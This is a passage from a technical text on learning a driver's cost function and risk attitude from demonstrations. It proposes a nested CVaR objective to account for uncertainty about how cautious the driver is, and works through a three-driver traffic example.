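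$$\min_\pi\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\delta^{\,(C,\rho)\sim P(C,\rho\mid\mathcal{D})}\big[\rho(Z_C^\pi)\big].$$

The inner measure $\rho$ represents the driver's caution about events, while the outer CVaR, at level $\delta$, represents the learner's caution given its uncertainty about the driver. Cheng and colleagues' questioning method already assigns probabilities to pairs of a cost function and a risk measure, and these probabilities could serve as the distribution for the outer CVaR.

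In the example, three drivers fit the two choices in heavy traffic equally well: a risk-neutral driver with a crash cost of 40, a driver with a crash cost of 20 who uses CVaR at level 0.25, and a driver with a crash cost of 20 who considers only the worst case. At $p=0.1$, following closely costs these drivers 6, 10 and 22 respectively. A learner that considers all three is therefore uncertain how cautious the driver is in light traffic, and it keeps back at a cost of 8 even if it only averages the three costs. Observing a single choice at $p=0.1$ would distinguish the drivers better than observing any number of choices at $p=0.5$.
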